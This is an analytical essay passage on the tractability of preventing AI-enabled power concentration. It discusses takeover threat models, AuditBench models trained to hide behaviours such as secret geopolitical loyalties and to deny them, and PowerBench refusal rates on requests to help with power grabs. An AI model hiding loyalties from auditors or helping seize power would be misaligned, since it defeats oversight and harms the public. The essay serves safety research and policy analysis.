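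A person worried about AI-enabled power concentration might therefore do better to join an established campaign. If privacy groups are a few votes short of passing a law against mass surveillance, one more skilled lobbyist could matter more to them than to a new organisation with five staff and no allies. Crowded fields can also contain excellent projects. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme found and supported protein design work that won a Nobel Prize. Someone who favours neglected problems can fairly reply that protein design was a neglected part of a crowded field.

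Small successes can even make a large one harder to achieve. Broi cites Joshua Kissel's worry that when a charity provides a service in place of the state, the people most able to press the government for better services may start using the charity and direct their complaints to it instead. Similarly, if AI companies agreed to voluntary audits, legislators might feel less pressure to require them.

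Increasing returns don't clearly favour working on misalignment over power concentration. If an alignment method is useless until it is finished, early researchers achieve nothing unless others complete it. Safeguards against power grabs may bring benefits more gradually. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and his co-authors suggest that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy but wouldn't work hard to make it possible. If so, a modest safeguard could stop many attempts even though a determined person could remove it.

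### Strong forces and powerful opponents

80,000 Hours gives two reasons why AI-enabled power concentration might be too hard to prevent. First, the forces behind it could be very strong. Companies will want to replace workers if AI is cheaper, and a developer whose systems improve themselves far beyond everyone else's could arguably decide what happens next. Second, the people who stand to gain are mostly powerful already, and could fight safeguards or hide what they are doing.

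Even people with good intentions would find the rules hard to write. Davidson and his co-authors admit that they don't know how an AI system should interpret the law when two parties make conflicting claims about it. Some steps towards a coup may also be legal, such as lobbying, which is an ordinary political activity. Someone looking for flaws in a computer network may be trying to repair them. A system that refused all such requests would be much less useful, giving a company or government a good excuse to switch the rule off.

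They argue that safeguards can still survive powerful opponents. If a company's contract forbids certain uses of its AI, a government can't rewrite the contract alone. If a president stopped sharing information about military AI with the legislature, its members would lose access to that information and could resist. Safeguards that take little time or money are also harder to attack, because nobody can claim that removing them would save much.

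The argument about contracts is the weakest of these, because a government may be a company's largest customer and can threaten to buy elsewhere. The argument about cost is more persuasive, and engineers can do something specific about it. If they can cut an audit from two months to two days, an official who wants to skip it has to give some other reason.

### Safeguards that backfire

Some work against power grabs could make them more likely, for example by giving plotters ideas. Publicity could also turn people who hope to gain power against safeguards they would otherwise have ignored. 80,000 Hours recommends using less provocative language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and choosing work that is hard to misuse. An audit for hidden loyalties is much less useful to a plotter than a detailed description of a plot.

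A safeguard against one group can also strengthen another. Giving officials more authority over AI companies may make it harder for a chief executive to seize power but easier for a president. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 3% from a company and 2% from the government. If government oversight lowers the company risk to 1% and raises the government risk to 3%, the total falls from 5% to 4%. If it instead raises the government risk to 5%, the total rises to 6%. A leader could also use the danger of a company takeover as an excuse to put allies in charge of AI companies.

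Law-following AI, which O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also recommends, poses a similar problem. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), if AI agents also enforced the law, whoever controlled them could gain unprecedented legal power, and perfect enforcement could prevent people from resisting unjust laws through civil disobedience. AI soldiers that refuse illegal orders would limit a ruler, but he could still use AI police to punish his critics for every minor offence.

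The obvious remedy of dividing control among several organisations doesn't always work. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined six AI systems in use under different political regimes, from the United States to China. They found that centralised systems run by executive authorities, particularly in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight. But when many organisations shared a system, responsibility became so diffuse that harmful practices could become entrenched. Human oversight was also largely ineffective where the people using a system didn't follow the rules.

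To avoid strengthening any one group, Davidson and his co-authors would have AI companies tell many of their own employees, government officials, legislators from every major party and independent auditors what their systems can do. Both a president's allies and his opponents could then use the information. This arrangement is more complicated than appointing a single regulator, and officials could still classify the most important facts.

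### The claim that concentrated power is safer

Some people think that concentrating power would reduce other dangers from AI. A sole developer would have no competitors and so less reason to neglect safety. If one country held all the power, great powers could no longer go to war with each other. Fewer people would have access to AI that could help them build biological weapons. If these benefits were large enough, successful work against power concentration could do harm.

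80,000 Hours thinks governments and researchers could manage those dangers in other ways, such as through regulation and better alignment methods. It also distinguishes a world where power is already concentrated from the struggle to get there, in which competitors who feared losing everything might take more risks with unsafe AI. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether power concentration would increase or reduce the other risks from AI overall.

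Critics of Davidson's case for working to prevent coups put numbers on the trade-off. Davidson had said that the case would hold even if human takeover were a tenth as bad as AI takeover. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy 100 units of value, a human takeover would destroy 10, and the chance of an AI takeover is 20% if no human takes power. The expected loss without a human takeover is 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. If a human takeover ended the danger from AI, it would destroy 10 units and save an expected 20, so preventing it would be a mistake.

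The reply is that plotters would probably succeed only where AI systems were already obedient, since misaligned systems could take the power for themselves. If the chance of a later AI takeover in those cases were only 5%, a human takeover would do 10 units of harm and prevent 5. The result depends on a probability nobody can measure, and a takeover of one country might not end a race with others. Many people also think rule by a few would be much more than a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. But this is a good reason to prefer safeguards that work against both people and AI systems, such as alignment audits.

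### Advice to most people

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration highly, but advises most people to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, because the field is at an early stage and badly executed plans could backfire. But it tells people who are well placed to help that working on the problem is "pretty likely to be your best option".

This advice is consistent with the ranking. The three-factor test estimates what an average extra worker would achieve, but people who take up this problem may differ in whether they help at all. An experienced constitutional lawyer could improve a draft law, while an enthusiast could do harm by publishing a list of ways to overthrow a government. When some newcomers would make things worse, the small number of people working on a problem is a poor guide to whether another would help.

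Bearing the risk in mind can also be useful. An engineer designing new access controls for an AI company's models can ask whether the chief executive should be able to bypass them. That takes a few hours and doesn't require a change of career. It is unlikely to be enough on its own, since someone has to develop the audits and laws that the engineer would rely on.

80,000 Hours wrote that it was hard to tell how solvable the problem was, because so few people had tried anything. Researchers have since produced some early results.

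### Audits for hidden loyalties

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) tests whether an auditor can find a behaviour deliberately hidden in an AI model. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as holding secret geopolitical loyalties, flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

The auditor was an AI system that questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about what was hidden. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

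Success rates varied widely around these averages. Using conversation alone, the auditor identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. With the best tool, the auditor found the hidden behaviour more than 80% of the time on some models, but the tool gave little or no advantage on others.

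If every run had an independent 58% chance of success, at least one of three runs would find the behaviour about 93% of the time (1 − 0.42³). But a model that is hard to audit once is probably hard to audit again, so repeating the audit helps less than this. A real auditor also wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and would have to decide which of the ten guesses to take seriously. However, the auditor in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might do better.

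The results suggest that audits are difficult but not hopeless. One better tool raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points, as you would hope in a young field where people are still finding good ideas. An army would need much greater reliability before it trusted an audit to rule out a coup. The researchers released their models, so other groups can test new methods without building their own.

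### Rules against helping with power grabs

In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors wrote that the rules governing AI behaviour weren't designed to prevent coups. By 2026, Anthropic had said that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI had said that its models should not erode civic participation. Companies can evidently adopt such rules quickly, but it is harder to show that the rules change what models do.

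Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, measured how often 24 models refuse requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. Half of the models came from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The 576 requests covered settings from workplaces to governments. Refusals were most common when the user would gain power by taking it from someone else:

| Request | Average refusal rate |
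|---|---|
| User gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and user gains none | 14.5% |
| User takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| User takes power from an individual | 13.8% |
| User takes power from a whole society | 41.3% |

The last two rows are parts of the third. The models gave at least some help in nearly 60% of cases where a whole society would lose power. The requests didn't specify any means, though, and people can legitimately take power from others. For example, a candidate who asks how to defeat the governing party wants power at someone else's expense. A perfect model would help with many such requests, so the ideal refusal rate is below 100%.

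The models do seem to respond differently to requests that involve taking power. They refused these requests more often than the combined rates for the first two rows would predict. They also became more cautious as the number of people affected grew, a trend that did not appear in a comparison set of requests that shifted no power. However, models that refused often in one category also refused often in the others, so much of the difference between models may come from general caution rather than from rules about power.

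Martorell and colleagues used a single message for each test and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A real attempt to take over a government might involve thousands of requests, most of which look harmless. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend that AI companies keep records and review them for suspicious patterns. Martorell's study also tested only how models respond to ordinary users, so it can't show what a company's executives could do with less restricted internal versions, or how a model built for an army would behave.

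Rules for government AI are mostly still proposals. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* mentions an American executive order that requires government AI to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and suggests improving these requirements and putting them into law. A statute would be a stronger safeguard, because a president can revoke an executive order without Congress. The paper also recommends law-following AI.

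### Transparency and whistleblower laws

Legislators have made some progress too. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, a law that requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It also gives certain employees more legal protection if they report such risks.

The law took effect only in January 2026, so it is too early for good evidence about its results. Its definition of catastrophic risk mainly covers deaths, injuries and very large financial losses, so it might not include a chief executive using AI to gain control of a government without bloodshed. Supporters of stronger safeguards could ask legislators to add secret loyalties and illegitimate seizures of power to the law. That would be less work than writing a whistleblower law from scratch.

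### How to tell a hard problem from an untried one

In an untried field, early work should make later work more successful. Researchers could check whether this is true of audits by keeping some of the models with hidden behaviours secret and testing new methods on them every year. If the average success rate rose from 58% to 90% as more people joined, the low starting rate would mostly have been due to a lack of effort. If it stayed near 58% after five years of work by hundreds of people, the problem would look hard. The tests should include models with no hidden behaviours, to measure false alarms, and more capable models each year, because plotters would have those too.

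Evidence about political safeguards would take longer to collect. Useful evidence would include whether legislatures adopt limits on AI that bind the government itself, and whether those limits survive when a leader finds them inconvenient. If a law passed easily but was abandoned during the first crisis, that would be evidence that the problem is hard, even though the campaign for it had looked successful.

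The number of serious attempts matters as well as their results. Suppose you think the problem is equally likely to be hard or merely overlooked. If it is hard, each attempt to create a useful safeguard has a 5% chance of success, and if it is overlooked, each has a 30% chance. Two independent failures would raise the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to about 65%, and ten would raise it to about 95%. With no attempts, it stays at 50%, so a lack of attempts is evidence of difficulty only if people considered the problem before leaving it alone.

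Funders could collect some of that missing evidence cheaply. The Future of Life Institute and Longview Philanthropy could ask their applicants and grantees which approaches they abandoned and why, and ask other experts why they decided against entering the field. If most of those experts never thought about the problem, lacked funding or feared that colleagues would find it strange, more people could still make progress. If many of them studied it for months and independently concluded that nothing would work, a newcomer should give that conclusion much more weight than the number of people working on the problem.
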